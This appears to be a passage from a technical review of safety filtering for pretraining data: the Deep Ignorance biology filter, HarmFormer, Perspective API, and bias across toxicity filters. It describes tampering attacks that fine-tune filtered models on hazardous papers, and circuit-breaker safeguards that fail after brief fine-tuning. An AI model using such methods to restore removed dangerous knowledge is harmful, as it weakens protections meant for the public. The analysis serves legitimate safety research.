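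The blocklist's recall is unknown because nobody labelled a sample of the 375 million pages it passed. If 0.1% of those pages were harmful, the list missed about 375,000 harmful pages and caught about 3.9 million, for a recall of 91%. If 0.5% were harmful, its recall was 68%. Having Llama label 10,000 of the passed pages would have largely settled the question, with a fraction of the effort spent on the flagged pages.

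The researchers publish no precision or recall for the classifier. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the web documents, almost the same share that Llama's labels imply. The classifier therefore seems to have learned how often Llama labels a page harmful, but it may not flag the same pages.

At the much lower threshold the researchers used for their main models, mistakes are easy to find. They read a few randomly chosen documents that both stages had flagged in the annealing data. These included a news item on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. A common error was flagging pages on the social and economic effects of COVID-19. Llama's labelling prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to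 lean towards "harmful" for technical text about COVID. The researchers say the filters probably have high false-positive rates.

### Blocklist alone against both stages

The researchers filtered each of the two training phases with either the blocklist alone or the two-stage filter, and trained a model for each combination. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in annealing. The two-stage filter removed 4.96% in annealing, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged.

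Deep Ignorance measured harmful knowledge with two versions of WMDP's biology questions. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt includes four options. In the cloze version, the prompt includes only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability per token. Guessing scores 25% on both. MMLU is a broad exam benchmark, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading.

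| Main phase | Annealing | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| List alone | List alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| List alone | Both stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Both stages | List alone | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

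All four filters substantially reduced the models' harmful knowledge. The filtered models scored at or near chance on the cloze questions, and their margin over guessing on the multiple-choice questions was between a third and a half smaller than the unfiltered model's. The differences among the four filters are too small to rank them, because each score has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points with 868 multiple-choice questions and 1,076 cloze questions.

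The classifier helped preserve general knowledge. Both models that used the list alone in annealing lost about 1.7 points on MMLU, while the model in the third row lost almost nothing. Better precision may not be the whole reason, because the researchers also replaced the documents removed from the third row's annealing data with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of science about the same. The higher general averages come almost entirely from LAMBADA, the last-word test on which Cohere's filtered models also gained. LAMBADA scores are erratic, and the same unfiltered model scores 47.08% in one of the paper's tables and 51.87% in another.

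Filtering did little damage to knowledge of ordinary biology. The researchers tested the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU separately and describe the effects on general abilities as minor. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. That is reasonable for a test of unrelated knowledge, but it excludes the subjects the filter was most likely to damage. A medical researcher might care more about the loss in virology than about high-school biology.

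In their summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers say the results moved them towards the view that under-filtering is a more common problem than over-filtering. The table supports this view for models like these. Filtering with the blocklist alone discarded tens of millions of mostly harmless documents, but general performance barely changed.

### Retraining the filtered models on harmful papers

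The researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning each model on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity when it encounters a forbidden subject. Before any attack, circuit breaking matched or beat filtering on the multiple-choice questions. A small amount of fine-tuning on the papers then restored the model's scores to roughly the unfiltered level. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text made circuit breaking fail, but it did not change the filtered models' WMDP scores.

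This is good evidence that filtering kept the knowledge out, because fine-tuning restores suppressed knowledge quickly but takes longer to teach something new. The attack was also demanding in one respect, because it trained the models on the papers that the test questions were based on. The ICLR 2026 version of *Deep Ignorance* adds a second attack, which uses 80,000 of the removed annealing documents, those the classifier had scored highest. With the same number of tokens, these documents restored less performance than the papers did. The researchers expect the gap to shrink for an attacker who has everything the filter removed.

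Still, the attack took only 17 hours on two processors, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. The researchers argue that good data would be harder to obtain than computing time, noting that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure includes the test questions, so it overstates the cost of the papers alone. They claim that a filtered model resists tampering, but don't expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data.

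Filtering also does little when the information is in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the papers' abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but the protection failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

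### What the filter probably misses

The blocklist's most obvious gap is plain language. The researchers told Llama to choose terms that are rare outside scientific writing, so a page that explains the same material in everyday words or uses informal names may contain fewer than two of them. The blocklist also misses short pages more easily, because a forum reply may contain only one listed term where a long review article on the same subject will contain several. The classifier was trained on lectures and articles and might recognise such pages, but the blocklist doesn't pass them on to it.

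The filter would need rebuilding for other languages, because the web corpus and the classifier's training text were both in English. Some scientific names are the same in many languages, so the blocklist would probably still catch part of the technical literature, but it would miss much of the rest. The classifier may wrongly remove harmless text in other languages. It removed a set of sentences to translate into French, and the researchers suspect that translation exercises are a common source of false positives.

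When O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead researchers, announced the results on a discussion forum, a commenter objected that a model could use general science and scattered hints in news and fiction to reconstruct what the filter had removed. Each source would be harmless alone, so a filter that judges documents one at a time would keep them all. Removing enough science to prevent this would ruin the model for legitimate use. The commenter acknowledged in 2025 that language models had so far been poor at such reconstruction, but the objection gets stronger as models reason better. The experiments don't address it because they test whether a model knows particular facts, not whether it can work them out.

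### Whether the test measures misuse

The researchers accept that WMDP's multiple-choice questions don't directly measure how much a model could help someone planning an attack. That person would need help with practical laboratory work and with problems that have no listed answers, which may also require a model to interpret images and use tools. The researchers defend the format because it is standardised, works at scale, and suits models that have had no training as chatbots. They also argue that a model ignorant of the underlying facts is unlikely to be much use to an attacker, even if it never refuses a request.

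That reply is fairly convincing for a model working from memory, because a WMDP score near chance is some evidence that a model isn't dangerous, even though a high score doesn't show that it is. The experiment with abstracts shows that the reply is much less convincing for a model with a search tool. The researchers point out that someone with such a tool could also search without the model, but a model that can understand and combine what it finds may still help.

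Another, narrower problem is that test-takers can guess many of the answers. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full set of 1,273 biology questions. To reduce guessing, the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. Based on the published totals, those three models would still score 27% to 34% on the remaining 868 without seeing the questions. The filtered models scored 34% to 37% when they could see the questions, so much of their apparent remaining knowledge could be good guessing. Their cloze scores were close to chance, which suggests the same.

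The greater weakness for judging the filter is that the blocklist terms, most of the classifier's harmful examples and the test questions all come from the same collection of papers. The researchers infer from the near-chance scores that recall was high enough. That inference is sound for the content of those papers, since a model can learn a subject from a few documents the filter missed, but it is much weaker for dangerous biology outside them.

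The results may not extend to toxic text either. The researchers tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of harmful examples. The researchers suggest that filtering works better for scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, most of which a filter can remove, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive.

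The largest open question is how the effect of filtering changes with scale. The unfiltered model answered 52.79% of all the WMDP biology questions, compared with 72.43% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training. A more capable model would probably learn more from the harmful documents that the filter missed, so the recall that was sufficient in this study might be too low for it. O'Brien notes that Anthropic's results were similar but that OpenAI has reported negative ones, and wants experiments on the effect of scale. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered* describes a public collection of 18 models, with checkpoints saved throughout training, that outsiders can use for some of this work. The researchers withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

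## A long-document classifier trained on a large model's labels: HarmFormer, 2025

The *Deep Ignorance* researchers had a large model label web pages on one narrow subject. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) did the same for toxic text in general. They had three complaints about existing detectors. Most suit sentences rather than whole pages. Sorting pages only into safe and toxic can put a page on suicide prevention in the same class as one that encourages suicide. The detectors also generalise poorly to other kinds of harm, such as misinformation, and have trouble judging intent. The team wrote a policy with three grades, had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply it to three million pages, and trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on the resulting labels.

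### Safe, topical and toxic

The policy covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation and radicalisation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm, which includes eating disorders and drug abuse. Each page gets a separate grade for each kind of harm. It is safe if it has nothing to do with the subject, topical if it discusses the subject neutrally or critically, and toxic if it promotes or enables the harm. An encyclopedia's history of riots is topical for hate and violence, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic for illegal activities. A filter that follows the policy removes only the toxic pages.

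Words alone rarely distinguish documents that discuss a harmful topic from documents that are themselves harmful. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index for training corpora and searched part of an educational web corpus for "vaccines cause autism". The top results included pages promoting the claim, a parenting site explaining that it is false, and a report of a court ruling against it.

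Some of the policy's boundaries are debatable. Mendu and colleagues give a Reddit thread with an abusive question about conservatives as an example of toxic ideological content, but it might count as mere swearing under other policies.

### A prompt tuned on expert labels

To build a test set with human labels, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out anything remotely connected with the five harms from a million random Common Crawl pages, which left about 50,000. They drew a sample of these spread across topics and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491 pages.

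Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience, labelled every page separately, then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. Their agreement was 0.77 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even specialists therefore find it hard to distinguish discussing a harm from promoting it.

The first step could have kept some kinds of toxic page from reaching the experts, just as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* could keep pages from reaching its classifier. Mendu and colleagues tested this step on about 200 pages, and it caught all of them. But they had found those pages by entering the policy's topics into search engines, so the pages were probably easy to recognise.

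They then wrote the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP), which gives GPT-4o the guidelines and some worked examples and has it reason step by step. TTP's scores for the toxic grade were as follows:

| Category | Toxic pages among the 491 | TTP precision | TTP recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
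| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Toxic in any category | not given | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The result in the last row is better than most of the others because a toxic page still counts as a success when TTP puts it in the wrong category. This is the right measure for a filter, which would remove the page either way.

It is unclear how much of this test set was used to refine the TTP prompt. Mendu and colleagues say they refined it to improve its score on these pages, but they also mention a held-out development set. The scores don't match the page counts. A recall of 0.57 on the 50 ideological pages is impossible, because finding 28 gives 0.56 and finding 29 gives 0.58. The recalls for hate, sexual content and illegal activities are impossible for the same reason. The scores probably come from only part of the 491 pages, which would make them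 noisier than the counts suggest, especially for self-inflicted harm.

The same prompt did much worse on other models.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP on GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| TTP on Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| TTP on Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| TTP on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

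Mendu and colleagues expected this, since they had tuned the prompt on GPT-4o. Still, lack of ability is unlikely to explain a recall of 3%, because a model of that size can surely recognise pornography. The model may have answered in a format that the scoring program could not handle. Whatever the cause, the prompt's performance depends on the model, so a developer who changes the model has to measure the errors again and probably rewrite the prompt.

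That is awkward when the model is a commercial service whose owner can change or withdraw it. TTP is public, but GPT-4o is such a service. For this reason, Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new projects use open-weight models with clear version numbers.

### Perspective API on whole pages

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) explains that Perspective was trained on comments from online forums. Developers have nevertheless often used it to filter whole documents. Perspective's documentation recommends a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so a high score is much weaker evidence of toxicity in a corpus where few pages are toxic.

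Document length is a worse problem. Perspective accepts up to 20 kilobytes of text and returns one score for all of it, according to *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024). But Hartmann and colleagues report that it scores only the first 501 characters. If so, a developer who submits a whole page gets a score for its opening lines and no warning. The limit could also explain why the ranking of documents in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* depended on how the researchers split them, since each split would give the classifier different excerpts.

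Mendu and colleagues avoided the limit by splitting each page into chunks of 500 characters. They flagged a page if its highest chunk score exceeded 0.4, the best threshold on their development set. This covers the whole page but makes long harmless pages more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless page of two chunks would have a 2% chance of being flagged, and one of twenty chunks an 18% chance. Averaging the chunk scores can miss harmful pages, since one hateful paragraph in a long page hardly changes the average.

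Perspective had good precision (0.80) but found only about half of the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to its training, which concentrated on hate, sexual content and bias. The label counts are consistent with that explanation, since 84 of the 167 toxic labels are for hate or sexual content, and a tool that caught exactly those would have a recall of about 0.50.

Another of their tests suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Perspective's recall was still only 0.55 on a public OpenAI dataset of short texts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, most of which is closer to Perspective's subject. It seems to miss much of the kind of text it was meant to catch, at least at the threshold they used.

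### From the prompt to a small classifier

Mendu and colleagues used TTP to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered web corpus. That total is only 0.03% of the size of the deduplicated Olmo 3 pool, which has 9.7 billion documents. The researchers then trained a small "student" model to reproduce the labels of the large "teacher", a technique known as distillation.

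HarmFormer's training data includes only some of the safe pages, with the rest of the data chosen to cover the sources, harms and topics. The paper gives the size of the selection as 258,000 pages, but the training, development and test sets add up to 281,000. The larger figure is probably right, since it matches the stated 90:5:5 split.

HarmFormer is a fine-tuned Longformer with 149 million parameters. In an ordinary transformer, every token attends to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. In a Longformer, most tokens attend only to their neighbours, which makes long inputs practical. Five small classifiers, one for each harm, sit on top of the shared network, and each returns probabilities for safe, topical and toxic.

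The table gives HarmFormer's scores for the toxic grade, measured against TTP's labels. The first column gives the estimated number of pages, out of the three million, that TTP labeled toxic, based on the published percentages.

| Category | Toxic pages found by TTP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 8,000 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 13,000 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
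| Illegal activities | 24,000 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 29,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sexual content | 36,000 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Toxic in any category | 101,000 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The more examples a category has, the higher HarmFormer's F1 on it, so HarmFormer may be poor on hate partly because it had few examples of it to train on. Hate and ideological harm are also harder to classify in themselves, and TTP had its lowest F1 on the same two categories. Labelling more pages and adding only the hateful ones to the training set would help tell the two explanations apart.

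The choice of network mattered much less than the training data. HateBERT, an existing hate-speech model, scored an F1 of 0.39 without further training and 0.81 after fine-tuning on TTP's labels. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, reached 0.82. A Longformer that read the first 512 tokens reached 0.83. Reading 1,024 tokens raised its F1 to 0.85 and its precision and recall by two points each.

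Doubling the amount of text adds a modest two points, perhaps because most toxic pages are short or contain toxic text near the start. Altemir Marinas and colleagues found that documents in one FineWeb snapshot averaged about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 1,000 tokens. HarmFormer can therefore read a page of average length in full, but many pages are much longer. According to its model card, the classifier cuts off everything after token 1,024, although the underlying Longformer accepts 4,096. Mendu and colleagues don't report trying a longer limit.

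### Errors that pass from teacher to student

TTP labelled both HarmFormer's training set and its test set, so the F1 of 0.85 measures agreement with GPT-4o. Nobody has published HarmFormer's agreement with people on web pages, although the 491 expert-labelled pages were available for such a test.

TTP found 79% of the pages that the experts called toxic, and HarmFormer found 81% of the pages that TTP called toxic. If the two models' misses are independent, HarmFormer would find roughly 64% of toxic pages, plus a few that TTP missed. For hate and violence, the same calculation gives 27%, though HarmFormer might flag some of the other hateful pages under another category. The true figures could be higher, because a model trained on another model's labels sometimes averages out the random mistakes in them, though not the systematic ones.

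TTP's labels for self-inflicted harm may be an example of systematic error. HarmFormer matched them closely, with a precision of 0.88, but the experts had rejected about four in ten of TTP's toxic labels in that category. That rejection rate is based on few pages, so it could be due to chance. If it is accurate, HarmFormer has learned to repeat TTP's mistakes, and each repeated mistake counts as a success in its test score.

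The most common false positives for both detectors were what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which describe a hateful act or statement without endorsing it. A news story about a racist speech usually quotes it, so much of the story's wording is hateful even though its framing is not. Tonneau and colleagues found the same error in tweets. Mendu and colleagues attribute some of HarmFormer's errors on these pages to noise in TTP's labels. Some of HarmFormer's apparent errors may therefore be correct answers where TTP was wrong, and only human labels could show this.

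TTP also grades the output of language models in HAVOC, a benchmark from the same project. HAVOC has 10,376 openings taken from labelled web pages, and TTP judged about 27% of six models' continuations toxic. In one example from the conference version of *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a review praises a doctor for explaining things and not having an "I know everything" attitude, and TTP labelled the continuation toxic. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the same loop in the use of Perspective.

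The OpenAI dataset is HarmFormer's only test on labels that TTP did not produce. It has 522 toxic texts and 1,158 others.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| HarmFormer | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompted with examples | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Perspective API | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

HarmFormer did fairly well for a model trained on web pages, and it beat Llama Guard 3, a much larger open-weight safety classifier from Meta. But going by the figures, it flagged about 21% of the non-toxic texts, against 5% for Perspective, a difference that F1 doesn't show. Mendu and colleagues conclude that their tools are superior, which is true by F1 on a set where nearly a third of the texts are toxic. A developer filtering a mostly harmless corpus might prefer Perspective because it wrongly flags fewer texts.

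HarmFormer's precision of 0.88 would fall on a real corpus, because the researchers removed most of the safe pages from its test set. The fall can be extreme. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a different classifier and confirmed only 2.7% of the 975 documents that classifier had graded severe.

### How much of the web is toxic

TTP's labels for the three million pages give an estimate of prevalence in each corpus.

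| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic in any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Altemir Marinas and colleagues object that studies like this one rely on samples, which can miss rare clusters of harmful pages. The objection is fair if the goal is to find every such page, but a million pages is ample for estimating the overall share, with a sampling error of about 0.04 percentage points on the 4.1%.

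TTP's own mistakes matter far more. If it finds a share $r$ of toxic pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share it flags is $q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the true prevalence. Solving for the prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}.$$

The next table applies this with TTP's recall of 0.79 on the expert-labelled pages. Its false-positive rate on ordinary pages is unknown.

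| Assumed false-positive rate | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

With an error rate of even one or two pages in a hundred, the true prevalence of toxic pages in C4 could be anything from 2.7% to almost nothing. The error rate probably also differs between corpora, because TTP tends to mistake topical pages for toxic ones and FineWeb has three times as many topical pages as Common Crawl. If TTP mislabelled one topical page in ten as toxic, those errors would account for about 1.2 percentage points of FineWeb's 3.9% but only 0.4 points of Common Crawl's 4.1%.

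TTP's estimate for hate is 0.2%, or about 0.3% when corrected for its recall of 0.61, which is far below earlier estimates. Altemir Marinas and colleagues repeat a figure of 2–6% for pages with hate speech in Common Crawl, from Luccioni and Viviano's detectors. TTP's policy is stricter, since it requires the page to promote hatred, but even the toxic and topical pages together make up only 1.4%. Most of what the older detectors flagged was probably not hateful. For sexual content, the two sources agree on about 2%.

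The filters that produced FineWeb seem to have changed the mix of toxic pages more than the amount. Sexual content is less than half as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl, but self-inflicted harm is nearly twice as common. Across the three corpora, 91% of the toxic pages in the self-inflicted harm category concern extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts. Mendu and colleagues note that quality filters remove many shopping sites and leave a higher share of pages on news and health. Such filters would keep a well-written article recommending a dangerous diet for the same reasons they keep a good article on nutrition.

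The paper's prose and its table of percentages disagree in several places. According to the prose, explicit pornography makes up 78% of the "overall toxic content" in Common Crawl, but in the table all sexual content accounts for only 2.2 of 4.1 percentage points, or 54%. The 78% is probably a share of the sexual pages alone. The prose also gives toxic percentages of 0.45% for C4 and 0.29% for FineWeb, which match neither the table's totals nor any single category. Finally, according to the prose, sexual content is the exception to the rise in topical pages, but in the table topical sexual pages rise from 0.5% to 1.4% in FineWeb. The table is the safer source because its totals are consistent with its categories if some pages are counted in more than one category.

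### A criticism of perplexity without a test

Mendu and colleagues dismiss likelihood-based filtering in a single sentence. They cite Jansen and colleagues' model of adult pages and say that perplexity thresholds "fail to capture contextual nuances". They didn't run that model or any other likelihood-based score on their own pages.

The criticism is plausible for an n-gram model. A model that processes only a few words at a time can't distinguish a page that quotes an insult from one that insults someone, and the OSCAR model's 4 out of 31 gives little reason to defend it. The criticism is less clearly true of scores from large language models, which use the context. Cohere's phrase score still removed expository pages and counterspeech far more often than harmless pages, but TTP might do the same, since its worst errors are of this kind.

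The 491 human-labeled pages would be a good test set for settling this, because they include topical and toxic pages on the same subjects. Scoring them with the OSCAR model would take seconds, and Cohere's method needs only a few written sentences for each harm. Mendu and colleagues released the set, so anyone could run the comparison. They left for later the experiment that matters most to a developer, which is to compare a language model trained on filtered pages with one trained on unfiltered pages.

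## Where toxicity filters disagree: types of harm, groups of people and languages

HarmFormer is one of many toxicity filters that anyone can download. A developer who picks one also decides which text a model never sees, often without publicly recording the choice. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of harm filtering, from lists of banned words to hand-picked sources. They also found that developers have become less open about such filtering, and by their reading, the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 don't mention it.

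### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how much the choice of filter matters by running seven filters over five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, taken from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Two were blocklists: the one used to build C4 and a list of slurs from the HateBase database. Three were classifiers: Perspective, a small open-source program called profanity-check, and the fastText model from Dolma, an open English corpus. The last two measured quality rather than harm.

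Across all five samples, Perspective apparently flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Perspective's low count may be mostly due to thresholds. The researchers removed sentences that scored 0.8 or more on Perspective or profanity-check, but the two scales aren't equivalent. Profanity-check also flagged about 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and fastText flagged 77%, so Perspective behaved much like a more selective version of the other two.

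Thresholds can't explain the disagreement between profanity-check and fastText. They flagged similar numbers of sentences, so profanity-check could have shared up to 81% of fastText's flags. It shared 35.8%, or about 950 sentences. Both flagged only a quarter of the roughly 3,860 sentences that at least one of them flagged. Nobody labelled the sentences, so it is unclear which classifier was right more often, and each may have been wrong about most of the sentences that it alone flagged.

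The blocklists also match different text. The words that C4's list matched most often were sexual, while the most frequent matches from the HateBase list included "slave", "of white" and "married to", which appears in many harmless biographies.

### Counting names and counting groups

Stranisci and Hardmeier mainly wanted to know which people's mentions the filters remove. They applied the filters only to sentences or documents that named a person listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and took the person's gender and origin from there. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" roughly means people born in formerly colonised countries and members of minorities such as African Americans.

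| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
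| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |
| Mentions per sample | 22,185 | 85,276 | 5,292 | 15,272 |

Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men, and fastText three times as often. Perspective's difference was small and could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that harm filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. They are right about the direction, but the effect on the corpus is tiny. At these rates, C4's list would lower women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the quality filter based on OpenWebText would raise it to 24.7%.

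Harm filters are also meant to produce some of the difference. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most was pornographic actor, which isn't among the group's five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. A filter that removes pornography will remove the names of the people in it. Determining whether it also removes too many actresses and politicians would require labels.

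A method based on famous names can show that a filter treats men and women differently, but it is less useful for studying hate speech, which usually attacks groups rather than celebrities. An article about Muslims in France, for example, may name nobody with a Wikidata entry. The method also gives no information about who wrote a page.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) partly filled this gap in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* by searching the same snapshot for words for nationalities and gender identities as well as names. They compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen what a chatbot receives and writes. C4's list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The guardrails showed similar differences. Both groups' rates are far higher than in the first study because the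 researchers calculated them on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged.

Because of that choice, the figures mean that the list flagged three quarters of the sentences about transgender people that at least one filter flagged, not three quarters of all such sentences. If other filters rarely flag transgender mentions, the list's share will be high even if it flags few of them overall. Showing that filters remove too much text about a group would require the flag rate among all sentences about that group.

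The most extreme result is for Central American mentions. C4's list flagged 99.3% of them in this set and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, but HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, flagged only 0.4%. These mentions look like sexual advertising, perhaps from a handful of sites with near-identical text, which may be a simpler explanation than bias.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The filters are probably somewhat better than this suggests, because the researchers chose the sentences to over-represent disagreements between filters and guardrails. The students agreed on 85% of decisions, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.46). Their reasons conflicted even on similar text. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated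 sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible.

The filters also passed text that the guardrails rejected. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, the three guardrails each classified between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels concerned intellectual property or privacy, which toxicity filters aren't designed to detect. Another guardrail, MD-Judge, classified 2,948 sentences under representation and toxicity, which the hate filters do target. These labels don't prove that a sentence is harmful. For example, all three guardrails rejected a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of bringing in foreigners to win votes, but one student wanted to keep it as a political viewpoint.

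### Why scientific papers look more toxic than the web

Whether a filter judges sentences or whole documents can matter as much as how it defines harm. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran the classifier profanity-check on each sentence in ten corpora and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was flagged. By this measure, 10.52% of documents in S2ORC, a corpus of scientific papers, were toxic, compared with 5.75% in C4.

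The likely reason is length. The median paper in S2ORC has 4,538 tokens, while the median page in C4 has 227, so a paper gives the classifier about twenty times as many chances to make a mistake. Suppose that flagged sentences occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per token. A document with $T$ tokens then has a probability of $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$ of containing at least one. If the classifier flags a share $q$ of documents, the rate is

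$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(1-q)}{T}.$$

The last column below applies this formula to the median lengths.

| Corpus | Median tokens | Documents flagged by the classifier | Documents flagged by a word list | Implied flags per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 227 | 5.75% | 0.01% | 26 |
| OSCAR | 423 | 9.58% | 8.97% | 24 |
| OpenWebText | 634 | 16.47% | 13.8% | 28 |
| S2ORC | 4,538 | 10.52% | 16.55% | 2.4 |

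Per token, the classifier flagged scientific papers about a tenth as often as C4 pages. If it had flagged them at C4's rate, about 69% of the papers would have counted as toxic. The estimate is rough, because documents vary widely in length and flagged sentences tend to cluster. Using mean lengths instead of medians changes the ratio to a seventh.

The word list, which Elazar and colleagues took from earlier research, shows the same effect. The list flagged nearly twice as large a share of S2ORC as of OSCAR, although S2ORC has only about a quarter as many general offensive terms per token. Some of the matches in S2ORC are presumably quotations in papers about language or abuse.

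The word list and the classifier also disagreed on C4. The list found almost nothing, because C4's builders had already removed pages with similar words, but the classifier flagged 5.75% of pages. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have picked up subtler toxicity that the original blocklist missed. It could equally have made mistakes, and they don't report its precision. A developer who removed every document with one flagged sentence would lose a tenth of the scientific corpus.

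### Quality filters as safety filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether the quality filters that developers often run anyway also remove harmful text. They trained two simple classifiers, one to tell Wikipedia articles from random Common Crawl pages and the other to tell OpenWebText pages from random Common Crawl pages. OpenWebText is a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. They then counted how many of the sentences flagged by the blocklists and toxicity classifiers passed these quality classifiers.

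| Reference for quality | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% |

The paper's text gives 93.5% instead of 90.5% for the Wikipedia filter, but the conclusion is the same either way. Deleting as many sentences at random would have kept 85% of the flagged sentences to match the Wikipedia filter and 55% to match the OpenWebText filter. Both quality filters kept more than that, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the filtered text than of the original. With the OpenWebText filter, the share rose by about a quarter.

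This is not very surprising for OpenWebText. In Elazar and colleagues' figures, profanity-check flagged OpenWebText at least as often per token as it flagged OSCAR, an ordinary web crawl. A classifier that gives higher scores to text resembling OpenWebText would not be expected to reject the kinds of toxic text OpenWebText contains.

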